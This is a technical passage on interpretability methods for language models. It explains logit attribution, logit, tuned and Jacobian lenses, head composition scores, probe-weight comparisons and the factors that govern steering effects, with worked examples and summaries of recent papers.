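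Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a component that raised every logit by 5 would seem to contribute a lot to each token without changing the prediction. The usual remedy is to replace *u* with the difference between two tokens' unembedding rows. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) instead subtracts the average row, which compares a token with the whole vocabulary. When Oskin removed components from a run, the residual stream vector became shorter, σ fell and the logits grew together. In some models, the predicted token's logit and its lead over the highest-scoring other token changed in opposite directions in up to 45% of cases.

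Suppose that two components write (3, 1) and (−1, 2), and that the unembedding row of token A minus that of token B is (1, −1). The dot products are 2 and −3, so the first component raises the logit of A relative to B, the second lowers it, and their sum before normalisation is −1. With RMSNorm, σ is the root mean square of the entries of the total vector (2, 3), or about 2.55. Dividing the dot products by σ gives contributions of 0.78 and −1.18 to the log-odds of A over B.

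Suppose a probe has the direction (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. Its dot product with the token difference is 0.2, so moving the stream one unit along the probe changes the logit difference by only 0.2 before scaling. Moving it one unit along the token difference itself would change the logit difference by 1.41. The probe may detect its concept perfectly even if its direction has little direct effect on the choice between A and B. For another pair of tokens, whose rows differ by (1, 1), the direct effect would be 1.4. The size of the direct effect therefore depends on which tokens are compared, so someone has to decide which tokens the concept should influence.

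In real models, tens of thousands of contributions add up to a logit, and most of them cancel. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and counted each neuron and attention channel (an internal dimension of an attention head) as a separate contribution. For a typical confident prediction, the 53 largest contributions added up to 90% of the net total, but it took 23,971 to reach 90% of the sum of absolute values. A component's percentage of a logit therefore means little unless we know which of these totals it refers to.

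Removing the top contributors also lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions, partly because the remaining components compensate.

### The logit lens

Direct logit attribution treats a vector as if it reached the unembedding unchanged. The logit lens does the same with the entire residual stream at an earlier layer. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to that layer's activation and lists the tokens with the highest logits.

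nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 forum post, *interpreting GPT*. In the largest GPT-2 model, with 48 layers, the top tokens often made sense many layers before the last. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" in earlier layers, but the model's final prediction was a comma.

The lens can also miss information that the model has. In one text, the phrase "when people say plasma" appeared twice. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. The model must have recorded the word in a form that the unembedding did not pick up. The post therefore presents the lens as a partial view of the activations.

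The architecture doesn't guarantee that applying the unembedding to middle-layer activations will give sensible results. A network could rotate its activations at every layer and still make the same predictions. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 mostly doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so the stream tends to keep the same coordinates. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

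In other models the coordinates seem to drift more. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In an example from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the lens's output was uninterpretable before layer 21. The tuned lens trains a separate conversion for each layer. This works better, but a trained conversion is another estimate, and avoiding estimates is the main reason to use the weights.

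Comparing probe directions with the unembedding is a particular problem in early layers. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that in models that learn the embedding and unembedding separately, a token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, is largely orthogonal to its unembedding row. There is therefore no reason to expect a probe that detects the current word in an early layer to match that word's unembedding row, even if the network relies on the probe's direction. In models that use one matrix for both, a match in an early layer may only mean that the probe has found the input token.

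### Comparing what one head writes with what another reads

A direction that the unembedding ignores may have readers inside the network. For attention heads, Elhage and colleagues proposed the composition score, which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, applied to GPT-2 small. Let *W*₁ be the product of an earlier head's output and value matrices, which turns the stream at an attended position into what the head writes. Let *W*₂ be the corresponding product for a later head, or its product of query and key matrices. The score is

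‖*W*₂*W*₁‖ / (‖*W*₂‖ ‖*W*₁‖)

where ‖*W*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *W*. If each matrix had a single input direction and a single output direction, the score would be the absolute cosine between the direction that the first head writes and the direction that the second reads. For randomly oriented matrices, the typical score is 1/√*d*, as it is for cosines. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small that is 0.036.

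Merullo and colleagues chose pairs of attention heads that earlier experiments had linked. Those experiments used sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". A mover head copies a name to the output, and several inhibition heads in earlier layers stop it from attending to "John". The composition scores between the inhibition heads and the mover head were not reliably higher than those of random pairs.

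Averaging explains much of this. A singular value decomposition splits a head's 64-dimensional matrix product into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another. The squared score of the whole head is the average of the parts' squared scores, weighted by their squared strengths. Suppose all parts are equally strong, and one scores 0.2 while the rest score at the chance level of 0.036. The whole head then scores 0.044, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

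Merullo and colleagues scored how well each part of a head matched the mover head's query-key matrix, using the other parts of the same head as the baseline. In an inhibition head in layer 8, one part scored five standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads also had one or two parts that stood out.

They then tested these parts by editing the weights. Deleting the best-matching part of a single head usually lowered the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%. Keeping only the best-matching part of each inhibition head lowered the preference from 0.7 to about 0.3, while keeping only each head's strongest part lowered it to 0.04. So the direction in which a head writes most strongly can have little effect on the next head that reads its output.

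They also replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of the direction that its best-matching part writes. The sign of the multiple determined whether the mover head avoided the first or the second name, regardless of which name was repeated. The direction therefore carries a position, not a name. In another test, they swapped activations along these directions between pairs of similar prompts. The swap removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the names and changed the answer in 35% of cases. Makelov and co-workers had trained a direction specifically for this task, which reached 111.5% and 45.1%. The direction read from the weights did nearly as well as the one optimised for its effect. This strongly supports using the weights, although the choice of heads relied on years of earlier work on this one model.

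A high score does not show what a connection is for. One part of another layer-8 head matched the mover head strongly, but deleting that part changed the preference between names by less than 0.01. Merullo and colleagues suspect that it points the mover head to relevant words in the context, but their tests gave inconsistent results. Low scores can also mislead, since no single part stood out for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences and depend on the keys written by an earlier head. Many newer models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on token position, so they have no fixed query-key matrix to put into the formula.

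### Overlap between subspaces

The composition score depends most on the directions in which the matrices are strongest. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) argue that this hides broader overlap between heads. They instead use the projection kernel, which compares only the subspaces that the weights span, regardless of strength.

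Take the *m*-dimensional subspace that one head writes to and the *m*-dimensional subspace that another reads from. The smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other is the first principal angle, θ₁. The second, θ₂, is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to θ*ₘ*. The projection kernel is

cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ*ₘ*

It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and *m* for identical ones. If the subspaces share some directions and are otherwise perpendicular, it equals the number of shared dimensions. For random subspaces its average is *m*²/*d*. In GPT-2 small, where *m* is 64, this average is 5.3, and a formula derived by Yamagiwa and colleagues gives a standard deviation of only about 0.11.

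They ranked all pairs of earlier and later heads by each measure and checked how well the top of the ranking picked out the 36 heads, out of 144, with a known role such as mover or inhibition head. The area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over queries, keys and values, was 0.395 for the projection kernel and 0.265 for the composition score. A random ranking should score near 0.25, since a quarter of the heads have a known role, so the composition score did little better than chance. The kernel also did better than the composition score in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. But for connections through the value matrix in GPT-2 small, two general measures of matrix similarity scored higher than the kernel.

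The two scores have a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% of either score, so which connections a researcher notices depends largely on the choice of measure. The kernel also misses some connections that experiments have established. Even for the most random-looking pairing of weight types in GPT-2 small, the spread of its scores differs noticeably from the formula for the random baseline, so a score slightly above 5.3 is weak evidence of a connection.

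We can also project a single probe direction onto the subspace that a head's query, key or value matrix reads and compute what share of the probe's squared length remains. For a random direction, the share averages *m*/*d*, which is 8.3% in GPT-2 small.

### Space and time neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, compared probe directions with neuron weights. They ran the names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines through the Llama-2 models and fitted ridge probes for latitude, longitude and date. High accuracy did not convince them that the models used these directions. A latitude probe, for example, might just add up separate "is in France" and "is in Kenya" features, each multiplied by that country's latitude. So they searched for neurons whose input or output weights had a high cosine similarity with a probe direction.

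They report no values for these cosines and no random baseline, which matters because they picked the best matches from many neurons. The typical chance cosine in the 7-billion-parameter model is 0.016, but the model has about 350,000 neurons, and the best match among that many random vectors would be around 0.07. A cosine of 0.07 would therefore be unremarkable for the best match in such a search, although it would be impressive for a neuron chosen in advance.

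Gurnee and Tegmark's better evidence comes from how the matched neurons behave. Dot products between the activations and the neurons' weights tracked places and dates well, although no one had trained these neurons on coordinates or years. One neuron in layer 19 had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed its activation at various values in prompts of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19", the predicted decade changed for all three works they show. They ran the same test on nine other neurons from that layer for comparison. Setting a different neuron to zero hurt predictions most in passages such as "making it one of the oldest cities in", where the next word was "Europe".

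These tests show that the neurons affect predictions about time and place. They are weaker evidence on whether the network reads along the probe directions, because fixing a neuron's activation bypasses its input weights and tests only the effect of what the neuron writes. To test reading, we would have to change the stream along the probe direction and check whether the neuron responds.

### Directions that the unembedding barely reads

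Direct logit attribution can miss a direction that matters, because a direction can matter without having any direct effect on the logits. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the unembedding rows are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves most of the space free for information that layers pass to one another. A near-zero dot product with every token difference is therefore normal for a direction that the network uses internally.

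Such a direction can also change the output through the normalisation scale. In the earlier example, the stream was (2, 3) and the log-odds of A over B were −0.39. Adding (2, 2) has no direct effect, because its dot product with the token difference (1, −1) is zero. But it changes the stream to (4, 5), which raises σ from 2.55 to 4.53 and moves the log-odds to −0.22. B is still more likely than A, but by a smaller margin. This kind of addition shrinks all logit differences by the same factor, so it can make the output less confident without changing the order of the tokens.

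In 2024, Stolfo and co-workers described neurons in several language models that seem to work this way. These neurons have large write-out weights, mostly in directions that the unembedding barely reads, and they regulate how confident the model's predictions are. In the same year, Cancedda linked such directions to attention sinks, which are tokens that many heads attend to when there is little information to move. The neurons act through the scale and the directions linked to attention sinks act through later attention heads, so direct logit attribution would give a value near zero for both.

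A defender of the method can answer the part about the scale by computing it. With RMSNorm, σ² is the squared length of *x* divided by *d*. If *t* is a token difference with the gain folded in, a small push *v* changes the log-odds by approximately

*t* · *v*/σ − (*t* · *x*)(*x* · *v*)/(*d*σ³)

The first term is the direct effect with the scale σ frozen. The second comes from the change in σ, and it is large when *v* points along the current stream and the log-odds between the two tokens are already far from zero. For the probe direction (0.8, 0.6), the direct effect is 0.08 after scaling, but adding the full vector raises the log-odds by 0.14, so almost half of the increase comes from the change in σ.

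Effects through later layers are harder to include. The weights show which heads and neurons read a direction, but each of these applies a nonlinear function and writes its output in other directions, which later components read in turn. Tracing every path by hand soon becomes impractical, so methods such as the Jacobian lens estimate the combined effect instead.

### Writes that later heads erase

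Direct logit attribution can also overstate a component's effect, because later components may cancel a large direct contribution. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. These neurons may free space in the residual stream by removing what they read.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers and a 512-dimensional stream. To measure how much of a component's output *b* is still present in a later activation *a*, they used the projection ratio

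*a* · *b* / ‖*b*‖²

which is 1 if all of *b* is still there and 0 if none is. For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the next layer and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of the third. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 90% of the first head's output. When Janiak and colleagues hid the first head's output from the value matrices of these heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The later heads were therefore responding to what the first head had written.

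This makes the first head look more important than it is. Janiak and colleagues chose four tokens whose unembedding rows aligned with the head's output, including "bottom" and "Church", and wrote prompts that made each the model's top prediction. One prompt ended "either on the top or on the". The head had a sizeable direct contribution in favour of "bottom" over "top". But its contribution stayed about the same when they gave the head unrelated text as input, so it could not have come from information in the prompt. For the other heads with the largest contributions, replacing the input changed the result a lot.

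The sum of all contributions is still correct in such cases, because the erasing heads have negative contributions, but it is a mistake to interpret one term without the terms that cancel it. Across ordinary text, the contributions of the first head and of the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which removes constant contributions like the first head's, and checking the result by replacing activations during a run. The erased output may still have been useful, since layers between the first head and the erasing heads could read it.

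They studied one head in a small model, but Patrawala and colleagues measured cancellation between successive layers in much larger models, which suggests that the problem is common.

### How far from the output the comparison works

Oskin measured the depths at which write-out weights point towards tokens. For every neuron and attention channel in six models the size of GPT-2 small, Oskin found the unembedding row with the highest cosine to the component's write-out vector, after subtracting the average row. A random direction has a best cosine of about 0.14 in this test, although its cosine with any one row is typically about 0.04. The median component's best cosine was generally no higher than a random direction's in the first two thirds of the layers, and Oskin reports that it was clearly higher only in the last third.

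Even there the excess was small, about 0.006 in the standard model and at most 0.066 in the five variants, which differed in how their neurons turn inputs into activations. The final stream scored 0.25, so the test can detect vectors that point towards tokens. Individual write-out vectors mostly don't point towards tokens, and the prediction emerges from their sum. The weights alone also don't determine what a neuron contributes, because that depends on how strongly it fires. Oskin found that firing strength accounts for about half of the variation in a neuron's contributions.

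One reply is that we shouldn't look for a single unembedding row. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits each neuron's weight vector into several parts, called vocabulary channels, and tests whether they describe what the neuron does. The descriptions beat random baselines at every tested layer in both models, but the largest gains were again in the middle and late layers.

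Oskin responds by replacing the unembedding below the last layers with a table for each layer, which represents tokens in that layer's own coordinates. Each token's entry is the average input to the layer's neurons when the token is put into the same position in many texts. When Oskin used the unembedding to describe what a component writes and the reader's table to describe what its reader picks up, the two descriptions had a correlation of −0.02. With the reader's table for both, the correlation was 0.28. The near-zero correlation comes from mixing two coordinate systems, so it doesn't show that the components are unconnected.

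The table also shows that read-in weights can be informative. Combining the table with a neuron's read-in row recovered about 59% of the eight tokens that activate the neuron most, 37 times the chance rate. The agreement disappeared for tokens further down the list. Because the table is an average over texts, this approach loses some of the independence from data that made the weights attractive.

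### A procedure for comparing a probe with the weights

For a probe fitted at a given layer, the comparison could go as follows.

1. Express the probe in the stream's own coordinates. If each activation entry was divided by its standard deviation before fitting, divide the probe's weights by the same numbers. Then scale the probe to length 1.
2. Fold the normalisation (the gain and, for LayerNorm, the mean subtraction) into every matrix that reads the stream, including the unembedding. For the unembedding, then use differences between tokens or subtract the average row.
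3. Compare the probe with the read-in rows of neurons in later layers, with the subspaces that later heads read through their query, key and value matrices, and with differences between tokens chosen in advance. Compare the mean difference with the write-out weights of earlier components.
4. Report a chance level for the search actually carried out. The best of many matches needs the best of equally many random matches as its baseline. Repeating the whole search with probes fitted to shuffled labels is stricter, since those probes share the uneven variance of the real activations.
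5. Push the activation along the probe direction and measure the change in log-odds, along with the change in the inputs of the best-matching neurons and heads. Compare the first with the direct effect and with the correction for the scale. A large remainder means that most of the effect passes through later layers.

The chance levels differ a lot between comparisons, as the values for GPT-2 small show.

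| Comparison | Random level | Value for *d* = 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with one row chosen in advance | Cosine of about 1/√*d* | 0.036 |
| Probe with the best of all unembedding rows | Depends on the number of rows | About 0.14 |
| Probe with the subspace one head reads | *m*/*d* of its squared length | 8.3% |
| One head's output with another's input, composition score | About 1/√*d* | 0.036 |
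| One head's output with another's input, projection kernel | *m*²/*d* | 5.3 out of 64 |

A cosine of 0.1 between a probe and an unembedding row is nearly three times the typical chance value if the researcher chose the token beforehand, but below the value expected by chance if they found it by searching the vocabulary.

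## Measuring what the whole remaining network responds to

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a network reads a probe direction because they define "reading" differently. One may mean that a neuron or head has weights along the direction, and another that moving the activation along it changes the output. A neuron can have weights along a direction while later components cancel what it writes. Moving the activation along a direction can also change the output even though no single component matches the direction well, because hundreds of components each respond to it a little.

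### Pulling an output direction back to an earlier layer

The Jacobian measures the effect on the output. Let *h* be the activation at some layer and *z* the logits that the remaining layers compute from it. A small push *v* changes the logits by approximately *Jv*, where the Jacobian *J* has one row per token and one column per entry of *h*. Let *t* be a list with 1 for "queen", −1 for "king" and 0 for every other token. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" then change by

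*t* · (*Jv*) = (*J*ᵀ*t*) · *v*

The vector *J*ᵀ*t* is the output direction *t* pulled back to the earlier layer, which is the gradient of the log-odds with respect to *h*. It is a linear functional, like a probe direction, so we can compare the two directly with a cosine. After the last layer, only the unembedding remains. If we hold the normalisation scale fixed, *J* is then the unembedding matrix divided by that scale, and *J*ᵀ*t* points along the difference between the two tokens' rows.

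Suppose the stream has two entries and only one neuron remains before the unembedding, with no normalisation. The difference between the two tokens' unembedding rows is (1, −1). The neuron has read-in weights (1, 1) and write-out weights (2, −1), passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. Each unit of its activity raises the log-odds by 3, the dot product of (2, −1) with (1, −1). When the neuron is active, the gradient of the log-odds is (1, −1) + 3 × (1, 1) = (4, 2). When it is inactive, the gradient is (1, −1), which is 72° away. Adding (1, 1) to the stream has no direct effect on the log-odds, but it raises them by 6 through the neuron if the neuron is active.

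In a deep network, the gradient is a similar sum of the token rows and the read-in rows of later components, each weighted by how much that component affects the output on the given text. Later heads that erase an earlier write reduce that write's weight, so the gradient accounts for cancellations that direct logit attribution misses. But the gradient doesn't show which component does the reading, and it holds only for the text it was computed on.

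### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, deal with the dependence on one text by averaging. For each layer, these researchers at the AI company Anthropic compute the Jacobian from the stream at one position to the final stream at the same position and at every later one. They average over positions and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, which gives one square matrix *J̄* per layer. (In practice they stop at the next-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.)

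The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by *J̄*, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The logit lens is the special case in which *J̄* is the identity matrix. Multiplying a token's unembedding row by *J̄* gives a vector for that token at each layer. The dot product of this vector with a small push to the activation estimates how much the push would raise the token's score, on average over texts and over present and future positions.

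The future positions matter a lot. After "Michael Jordan", the word "basketball" is unlikely to be the next token but likely to appear a few words later. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, points out that versions of the lens limited to the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using six kinds of prompt that require a concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. To name the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, for example, the model has to work out "Mars" first. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the logit lens and the tuned lens did on all six kinds, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. As *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* would suggest, the tuned lens was the best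 of the three at anticipating the model's output. But on the planet question it already gave "red" at 38% of the model's depth, where "Mars" would have been more informative. Because the tuned lens is fitted to the final output, it picks up any early clue to the answer, even if the model hasn't computed the answer yet.

The lens vectors also had larger causal effects. On two-step questions, removing the activation's component along the lens vector for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution, as measured by KL divergence, about twice as much as removing the logit lens or tuned lens component.

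Gurnee and colleagues also compared each token's pulled-back vector with its plain unembedding row. The two were nearly orthogonal in the first third of the layers. Their average cosine rose to about 0.7 over the next fifth of the depth and approached 1 in the last few layers. If the averaged Jacobian is roughly right, comparing a probe with the unembedding makes sense in the second half of this model but is almost uninformative in the first third.

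In another experiment, they split concept vectors into two parts. To get each concept vector, they took the model's activation after "Tell me about" followed by the concept and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts, which gives a kind of mean difference. The first part was the closest approximation they found using a sum of 16 lens vectors with non-negative weights, and it accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance. The second part was the remainder. They then asked the model to think of, for example, a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another sport by swapping along one part or the other, with all pushes scaled to the same size. The new choice entered the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials with the lens-vector part and in 5% with the remainder. The test favours the lens-vector part, since lens vectors are built to affect which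 word the model names, and the remainder may serve other purposes. Even so, most of a mean difference can be irrelevant to the behaviour a researcher wants to change.

### When a probe finds the average gradient

Lens vectors exist only for single tokens. To cover longer words such as "photosynthesis", Gurnee and colleagues built substitutes that are essentially probes. They had Claude write passages that end just before a given word and averaged the activations at the final position. They then subtracted the average for other words and multiplied the result by the inverse covariance of the activations, with a small ridge term.

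They justify this with Stein's lemma. If *x* has a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and *g* is a differentiable function, then

average of ∇*g*(*x*) = Σ⁻¹ × average of *g*(*x*)(*x* − μ)

The right-hand side is the direction of a least-squares probe, Σ⁻¹*c*, for the label *g*(*x*). If activations were normally distributed and the probability of a word depended only on the activation under study, a probe trained to predict that probability would point along that probability's average gradient. Fadnavis and colleagues argued that there is no structural reason for a network's gradients to align with Σ⁻¹*c*. Stein's lemma provides one when the label is the network's own output, but it doesn't guarantee alignment for an outside label, such as whether a statement is true, unless the network's output closely tracks that label.

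The assumptions don't hold exactly, but the substitutes worked. On two-step questions with single-token intermediates, they read and swapped concepts about as well as the gradient-based vectors did, and for longer words they did considerably better. One vector per concept could therefore serve for both detection and control in a large language model, at least for concepts the model is disposed to put into words. The substitutes sometimes gave the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does, which suggests that they also pick up correlated information.

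### Do individual weights favour the lens vectors?

The averaged Jacobian was meant to avoid looking at one matrix at a time, but we can also test whether individual components favour the resulting vectors. Gurnee and colleagues fed a vector of length 1 into the next feed-forward block, measured the length of the block's output, and divided it by the typical output length for random directions. For 2,000 lens vectors per layer, this ratio stayed near 1 in the first third of the model, rose to roughly 10 in the middle layers, and fell again near the end. For the write-out vectors of neurons in the preceding layer, it was near 1 throughout. They warn that the block may respond differently when the rest of the activation is present.

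An appendix reports cosines with the read-in weights of single neurons. The first test used six groups of 2,000 SAE decoder vectors, sorted by how strongly each vector concentrates on a few tokens under the lens, and assigned each neuron to the group that contained its best match. By chance, each group would get about 17% of the neurons. At the peak, the group most aligned with the lens got 42% and the least aligned group got 6%. The second test looked for each neuron's best match among lens vectors and an equally large sample of weight vectors from neurons in adjacent layers. The best match was a lens vector for about 15% of neurons in the early layers and 60% to 65% in the middle ones, compared with 50% expected by chance.

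| Test | Lens vectors, or the most aligned SAE group | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the next feed-forward block, relative to random directions | About 10 in the middle layers | About 1 for write-out vectors of neurons |
| Share of neurons whose read-in weights match best, six SAE groups | Up to 42% | 6% for the least aligned group |
| Share of neurons that match a lens vector best, not a neuron's weights | 60–65% in the middle layers | About 15% in the early layers |

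The result was similar for attention heads. Lens vectors matched the value and output matrices, which determine what a head moves, much better than other vectors did. The match with queries and keys was weaker. Gurnee and colleagues then switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that copied lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. At the most affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads from the same layers.

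The vectors match the read-in weights of later neurons partly because of how they are built. As in the one-neuron example, a gradient is a sum that includes the read-in rows of later neurons, so an averaged gradient should resemble those rows more than a neuron's write-out vector does. This can't be the whole explanation, because the early-layer vectors are built the same way and match poorly. The construction doesn't explain any of the match with the write-out weights of earlier neurons, so that match is better evidence that many components share these directions.

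The commissioned reviewer accepts the paper's central claim that models keep intermediate results in some shared set of directions, and replicated the main findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. But the reviewer was not convinced of every detail in the part of the paper that contains the weight analysis, and suspected that some findings there have other explanations or don't carry over to other models. The reviewer also expects the lens's errors to do more harm in interventions than in reading, because steering also adds the erroneous part of the vector to the activation.

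### Small models and early layers

An attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 small and medium failed. On 60 new prompts, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own top prediction lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. It was also worse at predicting each of the next five tokens. Using 150 sequences instead of 30 made no real difference. Leaving out the first positions of each sequence improved the Jacobian lens's median rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens's median ranks were between 1 and 43.

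Gurnee and colleagues had already partly answered this. Their lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token on Claude. They regard this as an advantage, because the vectors that best predicted the output were not the ones that best revealed or influenced the computation. The failure on later tokens is harder to dismiss, because the average is supposed to include those tokens. However, the test scored the lenses by log-probability, which also penalises scores that are only on the wrong scale. It did not look for unstated intermediate concepts or measure the effects of interventions. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have the structure they describe in Claude.

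The early layers of large models are a separate problem. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the first third of the model holds nothing the lens could find, or whether the lens fails there. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens: Making J-lens More Faithful on Early Layers*, argue for the second explanation. They suspect that errors build up as the gradient passes back through many layers, and they change three rules of the backward calculation:

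- They treat the normalisation scale as a constant.
- A common activation function multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. They treat this factor as a constant too.
- Where a feed-forward layer multiplies two quantities, they halve the gradient through each. If both grow by 1%, the product grows by 2%, and the halving removes this double counting.

The model still computes the same outputs. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the notes released with the fitted lenses, describes the two versions as a matched pair, differing only in their gradients.

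With the new rules, "basketball" appeared among the top tokens at "Jordan" by layer 4, instead of layer 20 with the original lens. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at "sushi" by layer 2 instead of layer 14. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models Blank and colleagues tested, but its advantage grew with model size. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens vectors from all layers reduced accuracy more than removing the other lenses' vectors did, on nearly every model. Blank and colleagues also repeated the feed-forward test on Qwen3.6-27B. The feed-forward block amplified both kinds of lens vector by similar amounts. In the later middle layers, it amplified them much more than it amplified the neuron vectors.

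So the near-zero cosines between lens vectors and unembedding rows in early layers may partly reflect errors in the lens. A more basic problem is that the effect of a very small push, even when calculated exactly, is evidently an imperfect guide to the effect of removing a concept. The R-lens does not compute the true gradient, yet its directions mattered more to the model's answers.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

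Averaging also hides how much the gradient changes from one text to the next. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, study this variation directly. They represent a concept by a set of tokens that express it and ask how much a push raises the total probability of that set. Let *p* be the model's output probabilities, and let *r* be a list with 1 for each token in the set and 0 for all others. To first order, the softmax turns the logit changes *Jv* into a change in the concept's probability of

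Cov*ₚ*(*r*, *Jv*) = σ*ₚ*(*Jv*) × σ*ₚ*(*r*) × Corr*ₚ*(*r*, *Jv*)

The covariance, standard deviations σ and correlation are computed over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. The first factor, which Shafran and Geva call capacity, is large when the push changes the logits of likely tokens by different amounts. The second, responsiveness, equals √(*P*(1 − *P*)), where *P* is the concept's current probability. It peaks at *P* = 0.5 and is close to zero when the concept is very unlikely or nearly certain. The third, alignment, is positive if the push raises the logits of the concept's tokens relative to the others and negative if it lowers them.

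Suppose there are three tokens, and only "green" expresses the concept. In the first three rows below, the probabilities are 0.5 for "green", 0.3 for "blue" and 0.2 for "red". In the last row, "green" has a probability of 0.01.

| The push raises by 1 | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in P("green") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The logit of "green" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | +0.25 |
| All three logits | 0 | 0.50 | Undefined | 0 |
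| The logit of "blue" | 0.46 | 0.50 | −0.65 | −0.15 |
| The logit of "green", when it is unlikely | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | +0.01 |

In the last row capacity falls together with responsiveness, because both weight tokens by probability. The factors are therefore not fully separate causes.

Shafran and Geva measured them in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral) for 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. Another language model completed 304 sentence openings, once neutrally and once for each concept. Shafran and Geva fitted probes and mean differences to the activations on these texts. A concept's token set contains the tokens that appear in its completions but in none of the neutral ones. This method is rough because an ordinary word may be missing from the 304 neutral sentences by chance.

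The squared capacity of a push equals *v*ᵀ*Gv*, where *G* = *J*ᵀ*FJ* and *F* is the matrix that converts small logit changes into probability changes. At the last layer, *G* is the covariance matrix that dual steering inverts. For a push of strength α, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs should be about α²/2 times the squared capacity. These predictions closely tracked the measured values for random directions.

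The eigenvalues λ of *G* show how sensitivity is spread over directions. Shafran and Geva summarise them as (Σλ)²/Σλ², which equals *n* if *n* directions are equally sensitive and the rest have no effect. The median was 23 for Qwen, 25 for Gemma, 30 for Mistral and 47 for Llama, or about 1% of the stream's dimensions. It was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13.

Mean differences had 90% more capacity than random directions of the same length and 26% more than probe directions. This supports the advice to steer with the mean difference, but the advantage is small compared with what is possible. If sensitivity were spread evenly over 1% of the dimensions, a vector entirely within them would have about ten times the capacity of a random one. By the same rough calculation, a mean difference with 1.9 times the random capacity has under 5% of its squared length in those dimensions, close to the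 6% to 7% that Gurnee and colleagues found with a different method and model.

Shafran and Geva found that steering mostly moved probability among tokens that were already fairly likely. As long as the text stayed fluent, the top 2.5% of the vocabulary received about 94.5% of the increase in probability, and random directions gave the same pattern. This is still a loose limit, because 2.5% of a 100,000-token vocabulary is 2,500 tokens.

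To study alignment, they computed the best push for each concept separately in each context:

*v*\* ∝ (*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *J*ᵀ*Fr*

Here *J*ᵀ*Fr* is the gradient of the concept's probability, λ is now a small constant, and *I* is the identity matrix. As in dual steering, the inverse keeps the overall change to the output small. In early layers, the best pushes for the same concept in different contexts were nearly orthogonal. They became more similar in later layers, but their average cosine stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. Vectors can differ in direction and still have similar effects, so Shafran and Geva also tried the best push from one context in another. It achieved less than 10% of the best possible alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

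In the example "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the calculated effect of pushing along the mean difference for "green" on the final prediction depended on which word was pushed. The last position had the most capacity but an alignment of only 0.14. At the word "green", seven positions earlier, the alignment was 0.88 and the total effect was 3.2 times as large as at the last position.

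On 16,000 passages of web text, they then compared pushes for which each factor was in the top or bottom quarter. Low capacity alone reduced the effect on the concept's probability by 84%, and low responsiveness alone by 95%. With low alignment, the push could make the concept less likely. The first-order effect is the product of the three factors, so a low factor has to reduce it. The experiment shows that the formula also works for pushes of realistic size, and that texts where only one factor is low are common, making up 26% to 31% of the cases compared.

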